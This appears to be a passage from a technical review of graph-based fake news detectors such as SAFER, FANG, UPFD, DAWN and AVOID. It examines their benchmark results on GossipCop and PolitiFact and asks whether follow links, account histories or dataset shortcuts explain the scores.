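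The improvement from 77.2 to 89.7 is harder to interpret because the graph model differs from the plain vote in three ways. It can use follow links, it learns how much each account should count, and its training gave fake articles three times the weight of real ones. The researchers never tested the model with shares but without follow links, so the account identity signal could explain the whole improvement. Later experiments on FakeNewsNet graphs have raised doubts about how much the links add.

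On HealthStory, the graph without text did barely better than calling everything fake. Adding the relational GCN to the text still raised the score by 4 points, a gain reported as statistically significant, but an ordinary GCN added only about 1 point, which wasn't significant. The test set had only about 90 fake stories, so a few lucky classifications could change the score noticeably.

All the scores are probably somewhat too high because, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers chose the models' settings by their F1 on the test set. This could explain part of a 4-point gap, but not a 26-point gap.

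### Why the vote failed on health news

Chandra and colleagues sorted the accounts in each graph by what they had shared. On GossipCop, 38% had shared only fake articles, 57% had shared both fake and real ones, and about 5% had shared only real ones. On HealthStory, the figures were 10%, 74% and about 16%. The GossipCop accounts that shared both kinds leaned strongly towards real articles, while those on HealthStory shared a more even mix.

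If a new GossipCop article spreads mainly among accounts from the 38%, it is very likely fake. The health data contain few such accounts, so most articles are shared by accounts that have shared both real and fake news. This is almost inevitable because the labels can differ between two stories from the same outlet. The same readers follow the Associated Press every day, and they can't easily tell that one story left out the side effects and another didn't. Dai and colleagues expected this difficulty, since judging health news often takes specialist knowledge.

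The score of 8.2 exaggerates how uninformative the health accounts are. Because 72% of the stories are real, an account that shared stories at random would share mostly real ones, so the plain vote labels nearly everything real and catches hardly any fakes. A fairer vote would label an article fake if its sharers had spread more fakes than the average account. The graph model could learn such a threshold, and its score of 46.3 suggests that this would help but still not produce a useful detector.

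Sharing counts need to be compared with the dataset average, as one of the paper's examples shows. SAFER correctly classified a real health story that RoBERTa had misclassified. The paper attributes this to the accounts that shared the story, which had on average shared 40 real stories and 20 fake ones. But that is 67% real, slightly below the 72% in the dataset as a whole, so these accounts were no more likely than average to share real stories. In a GossipCop example, the accounts that shared a fake article had on average shared 5.8 fake articles and 0.45 real ones, which is a strong signal because only 23% of the articles in that dataset are fake.

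### Removing the most frequent sharers

SAFER learns from unusually active accounts. Chandra and colleagues kept roughly the 30,000 most active accounts on GossipCop, because a GNN can learn little about someone who has shared one article. Verhoeven, Mishra and colleagues (2024) later rebuilt the dataset for *A (More) Realistic Evaluation Setup for Generalisation of Community Models* and found about 549,000 accounts, with a median of one shared article per account. SAFER's graph therefore covers about 5% of the accounts. Ana, who had shared nothing before the barbecue post, would not be in the graph.

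At the other extreme, Chandra and colleagues excluded accounts that had shared more than 30% of the fake articles or more than 30% of the real ones. They worried that the network would "simply map a user to a class". They lowered the limit in steps to test how much SAFER relied on frequent sharers. The hyperbolic GCN in the table, another of their seven GNNs, places accounts in a curved space with more room towards the edges, which suits networks that branch out from a few hubs.

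| Accounts excluded | Density of the graph | Relational GCN and text | Hyperbolic GCN and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared over 30% of either class | 1.00 | 94.7 | 93.6 |
| Over 10% | 0.78 | 81.9 | 82.2 |
| Over 5% | 0.71 | 77.2 | 77.1 |
| Over 1% | 0.65 | 65.9 | 72.0 |

Ten percent of one class is about 470 fake articles or 1,570 real ones, so the accounts above that limit are very active. Excluding them lowered the relational GCN's score by 13 points, even though almost nobody shares 470 pieces of celebrity gossip by hand. At the 1% limit, which is about 47 fake or 157 real articles, the account vectors had become so uninformative that adding them to the text made SAFER perform worse than text alone.

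The two hyperbolic variants stayed at about 72, still 3 points above text, while ordinary GNNs scored about 69, close to the text score. The relational versions may have failed because they have more weights to learn from the same few links. The researchers conclude that hyperbolic networks cope well with sparse graphs and with biases from frequent users. This is possible, but the hyperbolic models had no advantage at the 10% and 5% limits, so the evidence comes from only one setting of one dataset.

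### Are frequent sharers a signal or a shortcut?

If an account has shared 400 fake articles and almost no real ones, a platform could reasonably use that record to judge the next article the account shares. From this point of view, removing frequent sharers from SAFER takes away useful evidence, so its poor score without them is not an objection to the full version.

This defence is weaker if the account merely reposts one website. A feed that copies every E! Online headline reveals the label to SAFER, because those articles were labelled real for coming from E! Online. A list of outlets would work as well without a graph, and neither method would catch E! Online's mistakes. In one of the paper's GossipCop examples, the accounts that shared a real article had shared an average of 533 real articles and 97 fake ones. These accounts seem more likely to be automated, though people with a strong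 interest in celebrities could conceivably share that many.

Shu and colleagues found some direct evidence of automation when they ran a bot detector on a random sample of 10,000 accounts. On PolitiFact, it flagged about 22% of the accounts involved with fake news and 9% of those involved with real news. Verhoeven and colleagues also say that bots on GossipCop tend to share articles of one class. Bots' habits may be very consistent, but their operators can change those habits at any time.

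The thinning experiment can't show how much of SAFER's gain came from a shortcut, because each step removed links as well as suspicious accounts. Removing equally many links from ordinary accounts, as a control, would have separated the two effects. Verhoeven and colleagues, three of whom had worked on SAFER, came close to running such a control. They excluded the most active 1% of accounts, about 5,200, and kept the 30,000 most active of the rest. They also set every account's initial values to zero, so an account could get information only through its links.

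In this version, text alone scored 59.6, a vote based on the sharers' records scored 74.3, and a graph attention network with text scored 89.2. Adding the accounts to the text still raised the score by almost 30 points without the most active 1%, as long as enough other accounts with a history replaced them. The setups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the result makes it unlikely that a few thousand hyperactive accounts were the whole explanation. It doesn't rule out the E! Online shortcut, since thousands of less active accounts could also mainly share articles from that outlet.

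Verhoeven and colleagues then tested whether what a network learns on GossipCop carries over to another graph. They used 947 articles about COVID-19, 5% of them fake, and let networks trained on GossipCop adapt to a few labelled examples. Their best model had an F1 of 18.4 on fake articles, compared with 9.6 for random guessing. It scored 0.17 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect classification. The same network with random starting weights scored 0.14, so training on GossipCop contributed very little. They call GossipCop inadequate as an evaluation dataset.

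The COVID-19 data was a hard test for any method based on sharing histories, because its accounts had shared an average of only 1.06 articles each. But a detector would face the same difficulty with a new topic or a newly formed audience.

SAFER's baseline also lacked the wording of the tweets, which a detector with access to shares would normally have. On GossipCop, Karnam and colleagues measured 73% accuracy for a model that used only the articles' text. GNNs that also used the tweets and retweets reached 89–92%, and adding the accounts' histories raised this to 92–95%. These figures aren't comparable with SAFER's, because the tests used equal numbers of fake and real articles and evaluated the models on later ones. Still, the histories added only about 3 points to models that already used the tweets. People who share an article may copy its headline, name its publisher or express disbelief,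 any of which can reveal the label.

Donabauer and Kruschwitz (2023), in *Exploring Fake News Detection with Heterogeneous Social Media Context Graphs*, found a similar levelling-off in performance. They built a separate graph around each article and added one kind of information at a time. On GossipCop, once the graph included the tweets and the profiles of the people who posted them, adding retweets and samples of the accounts' other tweets made no significant difference. Retweets did help on PolitiFact, but that dataset had only 483 articles.

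### FANG adds publishers and stances

SAFER treats every share the same. If Dan had shared the barbecue article with the comment "this is from a comedy site", his link to it would look exactly like Ben's. *FANG* (Nguyen, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2020), short for Factual News Graph, tries to capture such differences by sorting each account's response to an article into one of four stances. These are "report" (repeating the headline without comment), "deny" (disputing the story), support in a neutral tone, and support in a negative tone, such as outrage at what the article describes.

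A RoBERTa model classifies the responses that aren't plain reports as support or denial, with 89% accuracy. It was trained on 2,089 pairs of texts. Annotators labeled some of the pairs, and the researchers inferred the other labels from those. In the data, an average article had 72 responses, of which about half were plain reports and 7% were denials.

FANG also includes publishers' websites as points in the graph, each linked to the articles it published and to other websites that its home page cites. A website's starting vector comes from the words on its home page and "About us" page, where some satire publishers openly describe their sites as satirical. Unlike SAFER, FANG also uses profile text, with an account's vector starting from the user's self-description.

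For each article, a recurrent network reads the responses in order, with each account's vector, its stance and the time since publication. It combines them into one vector, using learned attention weights. FANG adds this to the article's own vector, attaches the publisher's, and calculates a score from the result. Its training minimises the sum of three errors:

$$L = L_{\text{news}} + L_{\text{stance}} + L_{\text{proximity}} .$$

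The first term penalises wrong verdicts, the second penalises account and article vectors that fail to predict the account's stance, and the third penalises closely linked points that have dissimilar vectors. Only the first term needs articles that fact-checkers have rated, so in principle the other two should help most when rated articles are scarce.

Nguyen and colleagues tested FANG on 1,054 articles, 448 of them fake, with verdicts from Snopes and PolitiFact. The articles came from 442 publishers, and 54,461 accounts had responded to them. A simple text classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.553, close to chance. CSI, an earlier recurrent model of user responses, scored 0.691, and an ordinary graph convolutional network with the same kinds of links as FANG scored 0.706. FANG scored 0.752, or 0.718 without the times of the responses.

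Most of the improvement over text therefore came from adding the social information. Without time information, FANG was only 0.012 ahead of the GCN, so its more elaborate processing of the links made little difference. The text baseline was also weak, because it used word counts and averaged embeddings instead of a model like RoBERTa.

The researchers repeated the experiment with less training data, and with a version of FANG that left out the stance error:

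| Share of data used for training | CSI | GCN | FANG without stance error | FANG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.636 | 0.592 | 0.640 | 0.668 |
| 30% | 0.671 | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.704 |
| 50% | 0.670 | 0.680 | 0.677 | 0.717 |
| 70% | 0.689 | 0.664 | 0.709 | 0.723 |
| 90% | 0.691 | 0.706 | 0.741 | 0.752 |

Trained on 10% of the data, about 105 articles, FANG did nearly as well as the GCN trained on 50%. Including the stance error raised the score by 0.03 to 0.04 when at most half of the data was used for training, and by about 0.01 when more was used. This fits the idea that stances can partly make up for missing verdicts. The differences are small, though, and the measurements are noisy, since the GCN got worse when its training data grew from 50% to 70%.

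This ablation doesn't measure the value of the stances themselves, because FANG still received each response's stance as an input when the stance error was removed. Nguyen and colleagues didn't remove the publishers either, so it isn't clear how much the publishers contributed. The data had more than two articles per publisher on average, so the same publisher could appear in both the training and test data, and its vector could then identify it.

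On the related task of classifying 232 websites as reliable or unreliable, FANG's vectors for publishers reached a ROC AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.584 for the baseline. This shows that the vectors capture something about publishers, but FANG had already been trained on verdicts on many articles from such sites.

FANG correctly classified one real test article after giving the most weight to a supportive tweet from an account that described itself as a fact-checking organisation. It's sensible to trust such an account, but here FANG's classification largely repeated a judgment that a human fact-checker had already made.

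## Testing whether the links matter once account histories are known

SAFER's researchers never tested it with the shares but without the follow links. Later studies have run that kind of test on UPFD's data. UPFD is a detector that represents each account by its own tweets. Dou, Shu and colleagues introduced UPFD in *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection* (2021) and released its graphs, which other researchers now use to compare GNNs.

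On these graphs, removing or scrambling the links lowers a detector's accuracy by a few points at most, while scrambling the account histories severely reduces the accuracy of most detectors. But the graphs are a poor record of the real retweet paths. A different kind of link, between articles that the same people shared, does improve detection on celebrity gossip, even when the test articles are newer than the training articles.

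### An account as the average of its tweets

UPFD uses part of FakeNewsNet, with 314 articles from PolitiFact and 5,464 from GossipCop. Half the articles from each source are fake. Dou and colleagues downloaded the 200 most recent tweets of every account that had spread one of the articles, nearly 20 million tweets in total. They removed web addresses and "@" signs, used the language model BERT to convert each tweet into a vector (a list of numbers), and averaged the vectors for each account. Ben's vector therefore summarizes what he tweets about and how he writes. A simpler version averages word embeddings instead.

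Some accounts no longer existed or were suspended. Removing them would have broken the retweet trees, so the researchers gave these accounts randomly chosen tweets from other people who had spread the same article.

Calling these tweets a "history" is slightly misleading, because they were the latest ones at the time of the download, not the last ones before the account shared the article. FakeNewsNet first appeared in 2018, so many of the tweets probably postdate the articles. A detector working on newly published articles would have only tweets from before they were shared.

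UPFD builds one tree per article, with the article at the root and the accounts that spread it below. It infers who retweeted from whom using much the same two rules as Monti and colleagues. A GNN updates the nodes' vectors along the links, and their average over the whole tree summarizes the article's audience. UPFD joins this summary to a separate vector for the article's text, and a small network classifies the result. This is late fusion, except that the text also enters the GNN as the root's starting vector.

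### What the links added to UPFD

Dou and colleagues randomly split the articles, using 20% for training, 10% for tuning and 70% for testing. UPFD was 84.6% accurate on PolitiFact and 97.2% on GossipCop. The best detectors that used only the article's text reached 76.5% and 85.8%. A version of Monti and colleagues' network, given profiles and the text of comments, reached 83.2% and 96.4%, so UPFD classified only about three more of the 221 PolitiFact test articles correctly.

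They then removed every link, so the GNN processed each account separately before averaging. For this comparison they used word embeddings and Monti and colleagues' network, and no longer joined the article's text to the result. The first row of the table, for text alone, comes from their main experiment and uses the same word embeddings.

| Input | PolitiFact accuracy | GossipCop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
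| Article text | 76.5 | 84.6 |
| Article and account histories, no links | 81.6 | 93.9 |
| Article, account histories and links | 85.6 | 95.5 |

The paper labels both pairs of ablation results "Politifact", but the second pair evidently belongs to GossipCop. Links accounted for about 2 of the 11 points gained over text alone on GossipCop, and 4 of the 9 on PolitiFact.

The PolitiFact figure is not very reliable. Elsewhere in the paper, the same network with the same word embeddings scores only 80.5% on PolitiFact, although in that test it also receives the article's text separately. The two results for nearly the same detector differ by 5 points, which is more than the score changes when the links are removed.

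Removing the links also changes how much the article itself counts. Take a tree in which 100 accounts all link directly to the article. If the detector averages all 101 vectors without using the links, the article's share of the average is 1/101, or about 1%. Now apply one round of the neighbour averaging from the start of this report. Each account's new vector is half its own and half the article's, so with $n$ accounts the article's share becomes

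$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{n}{2}\Big),$$

which is 0.495 for $n = 100$. Links in a star-shaped graph can therefore work as a roundabout way of turning up the volume of the article's text. A trained network can adjust these proportions, but some of the 4 points on PolitiFact may have come from the text, which the ablation no longer supplied separately.

### Five GNNs and a network without links

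*The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (Karn and Jensen, December 2025) reports a more thorough test. Karn and Jensen used the UPFD graphs to compare five GNNs with a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network that has no access to links. The perceptron averages the vectors of all the points in a graph and passes the average through two layers.

Three of the GNNs are general-purpose: a graph convolutional network (GCN), a graph attention network (GAT) and GraphSAGE, which averages a point's neighbours but keeps the point's own features separate. The other two were designed for fake news. GCNFN is the name that later papers give to Monti and colleagues' detector, and GNNCL merges points into clusters before classifying the graph. All six networks received the same vectors of 768 numbers per point. Karn and Jensen used ten-fold cross-validation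 and published the average accuracy with a 95% confidence interval:

| Network | GossipCop | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 91.5 ± 3.9 | 82.1 ± 4.3 |
| GCN | 91.2 ± 1.7 | 70.5 ± 10.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 91.7 ± 1.8 | 76.3 ± 8.6 |
| GNNCL | 91.2 ± 6.3 | 80.7 ± 7.8 |
| GCNFN | 96.1 ± 1.6 | 82.7 ± 5.5 |
| Without links | 90.8 ± 3.0 | 74.3 ± 7.4 |

The paper's prose gives higher scores than its table for the network without links, at 93.9% on GossipCop and 80.9% on PolitiFact. It also puts GAT and GraphSAGE above 95% on GossipCop, while the table has them just under 92%. Karn and Jensen don't explain the mismatch, which affects their conclusion that the link-free network comes within 1 or 2 points of the GNNs, often with overlapping intervals. That network trails GCNFN by about 2 points on each dataset according to the prose, but according to the table it trails by 5 points on GossipCop, where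 the two intervals don't overlap, and by 8 on PolitiFact.

The PolitiFact results can't settle much in either case. Each test fold has about 31 articles, so one article changes a fold's score by about 3 points. The plain GCN also did worse than the network without links. Overlapping intervals don't show that two networks are equally good. Every network was compared on the same articles, so intervals for the differences between networks would have been more informative.

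GCNFN's lead on GossipCop is the table's best evidence that links help, but GCNFN had another advantage. According to Karn and Jensen's description, it is the only model that joins a separate text vector to the output of its graph layers. The link-free network receives the article as one of an average of 58 items on GossipCop, less than 2% of its input. All four GNNs without the separate text vector scored within a point of the link-free network on GossipCop.

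The link-free network has a second handicap, because it averages the accounts before any other processing. Suppose one number per account measures how conspiratorial its tweets are. One article has four sharers with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and another has four with 0.5 each. Both average 0.5, so the link-free network gets the same input for both articles. A GNN transforms each account's number before the final average. It could, for example, subtract 0.5 and set negative results to zero, which gives averages of 0.25 and 0 even if no accounts are linked. So a GNN could beat this baseline without getting anything useful from the links. Dou and colleagues' version without links is the fairer control because it processes each account before averaging.

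Both handicaps favour the GNNs, which makes it more striking that the gap on GossipCop was so small.

### Shuffling histories and rewiring links

Karn and Jensen also ran the experiment that was missing from the work on cascade shape. They kept the accounts, rewired the links in each graph at random, and trained the networks again. On GossipCop, accuracy stayed above 90%. On PolitiFact, most networks rose well above 70%, and GAT, the best of them, was only slightly better than the network without links. The results are published as learning curves without a table, so small losses could be hard to see. But a detector that depended on who retweeted from whom should have lost much of its accuracy.

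In the opposite experiment, they kept the links and shuffled the vectors across the whole dataset, so Ben's place in the tree might hold the vector of an account from an unrelated article. Performance fell sharply for most networks. On GossipCop, GAT and GraphSAGE fell to the level of guessing, which is 50% here.

GCN and GNNCL, however, still reached about 80% on GossipCop. Karn and Jensen suggest that these two networks picked up the size or density of the graphs, which is related to the labels. The way a GCN weighs neighbours makes this plausible. It multiplies the contribution of point $u$ to point $v$ by

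$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}},$$

where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the numbers of links at each point, counting one link from each point to itself. These weights don't add up to 1. If every point in a star starts with the number 1, one round gives an average of 0.85 for a star with 10 accounts and 0.63 for a star with 100. The output therefore reveals how many accounts there are. Averaging neighbours, as GraphSAGE does, gives 1 for both stars, and so does GAT, whose weights always add up to 1. These are also the two networks that fell to guessing.

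The structure of the GossipCop graphs is enough by itself for 80% accuracy, but this signal seems to come mostly from graph size. It adds little once a detector has the account histories, and a detector could get it by counting sharers, without a GNN.

An older result for follow links is similar. Han, Karunasekeran and Leckie (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Fake News Detection*, trained the original GNNCL on FakeNewsNet without text, using only numbers such as an account's age and follower count. They linked tweets in the same cascade based on mentions and timing. Adding follow links changed accuracy from 81.1% to 80.5% on PolitiFact and from 84.4% to 84.1% on GossipCop. Twitter limited requests for follow data much more strictly than requests for tweets, so they left the follow links out.

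### Artificial graphs where links do matter

The networks might have ignored the links because they are bad at learning from links. To check this, Karn and Jensen made artificial graphs of two classes. In the first, nearly every point was linked to every other, and in the second, all the points were linked to a single hub.

When the points' features clearly indicated the class, all the networks were almost perfect, including the one without links. When the features were pure noise, the link-free network did no better than chance, while the GNNs did much better and GAT did best. The GNNs also did better when 20% of the features were misleading. When the clean features were shuffled, the link-free network fell to chance, but the GNNs stayed fairly stable. Karn and Jensen report that the GNNs' advantage was up to 20 points when features were noisy or shuffled.

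This shows that GNNs can use links, at least when the pattern is obvious. It doesn't show how useful better records of retweets would be, because no retweet tree looks like the first class, in which all accounts are linked to one another. With 50 accounts, a tree has 49 links, while a fully linked graph has 1,225. True and false cascades differ far more subtly, and most of their differences disappear when cascades of equal size are compared.

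### Why most accounts are one step from the article

Karn and Jensen found that over 75% of the points in the UPFD graphs are one step from the root. For each article, they also divided the number of accounts linked directly to it by the number of accounts in its graph. The average was 0.77 on GossipCop and 0.61 on PolitiFact, so the 75% figure fits GossipCop better. A GNN has few longer paths to learn from in a graph like this.

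Some of this flatness is real. The root is an article rather than a tweet, so anyone who posts its link without having seen another tweet about it belongs one step from the root. Celebrity news probably gets a lot of this kind of sharing.

The rest may come from how Twitter records retweets. *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model* (2024) points out that Twitter credits every retweet to the original post, so a chain of retweets appears as a star.

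UPFD's rules are meant to recover lost retweet paths, but they can only produce guesses. The description of UPFD also puts the article first in the retweet sequence, with no separate point for the account that originally posted it, so a retweet credited to that account would link directly to the article. Neither Dou and colleagues nor Karn and Jensen report how many of the direct links are independent posts and how many are retweets whose path was lost.

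Twitter's flat records credit every retweet to the original poster, not to the people who passed the post on, and this can greatly change how accounts rank. DeVerna and colleagues took 10,000 cascades about the 2022 US midterm elections and ranked accounts by the retweets they attracted, using first Twitter's records and then inferred paths. The rank correlation between the two lists was only 0.19 to 0.33, depending on the assumptions, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On Bluesky, a similar platform, it was 0.45 to 0.61.

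Better access wouldn't fully solve the problem. Facebook's own researchers used records of clicks to work out who had reshared from whom, but couldn't tell which reshare to credit when someone had clicked on several before resharing.

The rewiring test shows that the links recorded in two datasets contribute little. If some of those links are already wrong, replacing them with random ones does less damage than replacing correct links would. Nobody has run the same test on true retweet paths, because no public dataset contains them.

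### What the network without links still receives

Karn and Jensen conclude that the features of the points, not the links, produce the high scores. For GossipCop, they attribute this to the emotional and stylised language of celebrity news, which BERT would capture well. That explanation would make sense if the features described the articles, but nearly all of them describe accounts. PyTorch Geometric, a software library for GNNs, distributes the UPFD graphs. Its documentation, *torch_geometric.datasets.UPFD*, states that the 768 numbers encode users' past tweets, which agrees with Dou and colleagues' description of how they built the data.

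The network without links thus receives an average of what the article's sharers tweet about. If Ben, Cleo and Dan mostly tweet about government cover-ups, the average will reflect that regardless of who retweeted whom. This is an account identity signal, even though the vectors contain no names. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of graph structure. It isn't evidence that social context is useless, because almost all of the input to the network without links is social context.

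On GossipCop, the vectors may also identify individual accounts. *Network Prebunking Problem* (2025) merged all the UPFD graphs into one network per dataset to study which users to warn about misinformation. The separate GossipCop graphs contain 308,798 account entries, but the merged network has only about 75,900 accounts, so an account appears in four articles' graphs on average, compared with 1.3 on PolitiFact.

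An account's vector is built from the same 200 tweets whichever article it shared, so the vector nearly identifies the account. A network could therefore recognise accounts from its training data, as Monti and colleagues' detector might have done. This could help explain why account histories help so much on GossipCop and less on PolitiFact. None of these studies tested for this by holding out accounts from training.

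*Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection* (Kuntur, Krzywda and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs that link texts with similar wording and contain no accounts. Its finding that GNNs beat link-free models by wide margins on seven datasets therefore doesn't seem to contradict the results above.

### The same graphs in a language model's prompt

Converting each account to 768 numbers loses a lot of what its owner wrote. In *TAGFN*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the UPFD graphs with the original text, so a language model could read the article, the sharers' tweets and a description of the links. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 221 PolitiFact articles after showing it one labelled example of each class.

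| Prompt | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Article | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| Article and sharers' tweets | 76.0 | 73.6 |
| Article, sharers' tweets and links | 78.3 | 78.8 |

Adding the tweets corrected a net 16 articles and adding the links corrected another 5, so the tweets improved accuracy more, but the links improved F1 more. A difference of five articles could easily be chance, and the scores were also very sensitive to the prompt. The model was 51% accurate without examples, and its accuracy fell back to 56% with three examples per class, a drop that Liu and colleagues attribute to the length of the prompt.

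They also tried larger models but didn't compare their results with and without links. GPT-4.1, with no examples, was 84.6% accurate, slightly ahead of a GNN trained on the dataset (84.2%), and GPT-5 reached 85.1%. The GPT models might not do as well on new political stories, because PolitiFact's verdicts on these articles had been online for years and the models may have memorized some of them.

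On GossipCop, by contrast, Qwen3-8B reached 65.9% with one example per class, while the trained GNN reached 96.7%. The sharers' tweets contain little that a small model can use as a general sign of fake news. The GNN presumably does so much better because it was trained on over a thousand labelled examples of how these particular audiences behave.

### Old articles for training, new ones for testing

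Random splits favour detectors that can recognise a topic or an audience from their training data. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared random splits with splits by date, which used the oldest 70% of posts for training and the newest 20% for testing. Two of its datasets, Twitter 15 and Twitter 16, have four classes: true rumours, false rumours, unverified rumours and posts that aren't rumours. The graph detector was Bi-GCN, which passes information down and up the tree of comments under a post.

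| Accuracy | Twitter 15, random | Twitter 15, by date | Twitter 16, random | Twitter 16, by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the post (BERT) | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Text and author's profile | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Comment graph (Bi-GCN) | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

Guessing scores about 0.24. On Twitter 15, the comment graph scores 22 points higher than text with the random split, but only 5 points higher with the split by date. On Twitter 16, the lead shrinks from 26 points to 11. On Weibo data, Bi-GCN does worse than text with both splits.

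Mu and colleagues traced most of the drop to the text of the original posts, since random splits put copies of the same rumour in both the training and test sets. When they removed the post's text from the detector that also used profiles, its accuracy on Twitter 15 was about 0.38 with either split. Profiles apparently didn't go out of date, but they provided very little information. Each post came from a different user, so this detector couldn't benefit from having seen a user before.

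The experiment has no version of Bi-GCN with the comments but without the links, so Bi-GCN's remaining lead could come entirely from what people wrote. On Weibo, comments under false rumours often included words such as "false" and "truth". A detector that used only the comments, in order and without a graph, was 94% accurate on the newest posts in one dataset.

Kim and colleagues trained UPFD and several other detectors on older FakeNewsNet articles and tested them on the latest 20%. The resulting F1 scores aren't comparable with the accuracies above, because this selection of articles is larger than UPFD's own and isn't balanced on GossipCop.

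| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Article text (BERT) | 81.7 | 69.1 |
| UPFD | 82.1 | 77.8 |
| GCNFN | 82.3 | 82.9 |
| GCN with links between articles | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| DAWN | 89.8 | 93.0 |

UPFD's advantage over text has almost disappeared on PolitiFact, where the test set has only about 120 articles. On GossipCop the advantage is still nearly 9 points, perhaps because many of the same accounts were active in both periods.

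The GCN in the fourth row uses the sharing graph that Kim and colleagues compress into a table of articles. Two articles are linked if the same people shared both. Its features contain only the text of each article, so the detector gets information about accounts only from the links. The links add 1.3 points over BERT alone on PolitiFact and 15.6 on GossipCop.

The difference between the two datasets matches how reliable their links are. On GossipCop, 93% of the total link weight joins two articles with the same verdict, compared with about 65% expected for random pairs. On PolitiFact the figures are 72% and 50%, so more than a quarter of the link weight is misleading.

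DAWN, Kim and colleagues' own detector, tries to weaken the misleading links. They noticed that people who share an article within 30 minutes on PolitiFact, or 5 minutes on GossipCop, are especially likely to share consistently fake or consistently real news. For each link, DAWN counts how many of the shares behind it were early or late and how many came from habitually early sharers. A small neural network then turns these counts into a new weight for the link. The proportion of link weight between articles with the same verdict rises to 82% on PolitiFact and 95% on GossipCop. Replacing the counts with random numbers lowered F1 from 89.8 to 58.9 on PolitiFact and from 93.0 to 79.7 on GossipCop.

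DAWN's links clearly matter in a way that UPFD's don't. But DAWN links two articles based on which accounts shared them, so its links contain the information about account identity that UPFD stores in each node's features.

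## When few interactions are visible

A detector that uses an account graph has little information when the graph is nearly empty. That can happen because the post is only minutes old, because few accounts ever react to it, or because researchers can't obtain the data. Waiting solves the problem for a new post, but the story spreads in the meantime. It doesn't help with the many posts that people ignore. In the Reddit collection that Karnam and colleagues used, 40% of the 971,806 posts with text had no comments. Lack of access to the data affects only outsiders, because the platform has its own records.

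Some researchers simulate the missing reactions, and others try to get more out of the few links they have. AVOID, a system from January 2026 that uses a language model to simulate the audience's reactions, beat the best competing detectors by about 2 to 3 points without using any real reactions to the articles it classified. Much of that gain probably comes from the language model's existing knowledge and the information it retrieves rather than from the simulated spread.

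### Two sharers and two hundred

Suppose 60% of the accounts that share a typical false story have mostly shared false stories before, compared with 40% of those that share a typical true one. A detector looks up the sharers' records and goes with the majority, tossing a coin if they split evenly. With one sharer, it is right 60% of the time. With two, it is still right 60% of the time, because both records indicate the correct answer in 36% of cases and they disagree in another 48%, where the coin toss is right half the time. With 200 sharers, the detector is right 99.8% of the time.

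The share of accounts with a bad record varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}} ,$$

which is 0.35 for two sharers and 0.035 for 200. The detector has to notice a difference of 0.1 from an even split, so two sharers tell it very little.

Real sharers aren't independent, since friends with similar habits pass stories to one another. If the correlation between any two sharers' records is $\rho$, then $n$ sharers are worth about

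$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 200 sharers are worth about 10, and a vote among 10 independent sharers is right 73% of the time. Large audiences still help, but much less than the simple calculation suggests.

GNNs have the same weakness on graphs in general. *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias* (2024) proves that GNNs tend to be less likely to misclassify points with many neighbours, although this also depends on how similar and how diverse the neighbours are. *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) measures the error rate and finds that it falls steeply over the first few neighbours. It also suggests a second cause, which is that well-connected points are more likely to have a labelled neighbour and so have more influence on what the network learns.

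This may be why Monti and colleagues' per-cascade detector needed at least six tweets, and why SAFER performed worse than text alone once enough of the frequent sharers were excluded.

### An audience played by a language model

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Ahead of the Spread*, designed AVOID for articles that nobody has shared yet. It needs only the article's text and any image. Suppose the barbecue article has just appeared:

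1. A small text classifier based on BERT reads the article. If it is confident, AVOID accepts its verdict and skips the simulation. If it is unsure, AVOID continues.
2. The simulation uses personas that the researchers prepared in advance. They grouped training articles by topic and the comments on each topic by viewpoint, and had a language model describe the kind of person behind each group. The model then wrote a comment in character and revised the persona if the comment was too unlike the real ones. One persona is a "Strong Trump supporter".
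3. Each persona goes to an agent, which is the language model DeepSeek-V3 playing one person. The agents occupy a network copied from part of a real one. Most are "diffusers", who can comment, forward, like or just look. A few are "verifiers", modelled on influential users, who can also check facts with outside tools and broadcast a warning.
4. A few random agents receive the article. Agents who see it choose an action based on their persona, what their friends have recently done and a longer-term memory. When one agent's share gets a neighbour to engage, AVOID adds a link between them. The spread stops at a fixed depth.
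5. A graph attention network turns the simulated graph into a vector $\mu_g$, and a separate network turns the article into a vector $\mu_c$. AVOID mixes the two, using a learned weight $a$ between 0 and 1, and classifies the result:

$$o = a\,\mu_c + (1-a)\,\mu_g .$$

The split between diffusers and verifiers imitates real discussions, in which the researchers found that only about 2–6% of comments contained any interpretation or checking and the rest were quick reactions. Verifiers keep written guidelines, which the language model revises whenever a verifier misjudges an article with a known verdict.

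Gu and colleagues compared AVOID with 14 detectors that use no data on how articles actually spread, several of which use only text. The table shows a selection of these detectors. HAN is an older network that weighs words and sentences. ARG gives a small detector a language model's reasons for and against an article, and AdStyle trains on articles that a language model has rewritten in other styles. GenFEND adds generated comments, and BREAK uses images as well as text. The last row is a baseline calculated from the class sizes.

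| Detector | PolitiFact accuracy | GossipCop accuracy | Weibo accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.1 | 82.8 | 86.3 |
| HAN | 85.7 | 83.7 | 86.3 |
| ARG | 92.6 | 85.2 | 90.8 |
| AdStyle | 89.9 | 85.7 | 91.8 |
| GenFEND | 89.9 | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| BREAK | 92.0 | 86.4 | 89.9 |
| AVOID | 96.0 | 88.2 | 93.6 |
| Same answer every time | 53 | 77 | 59 |

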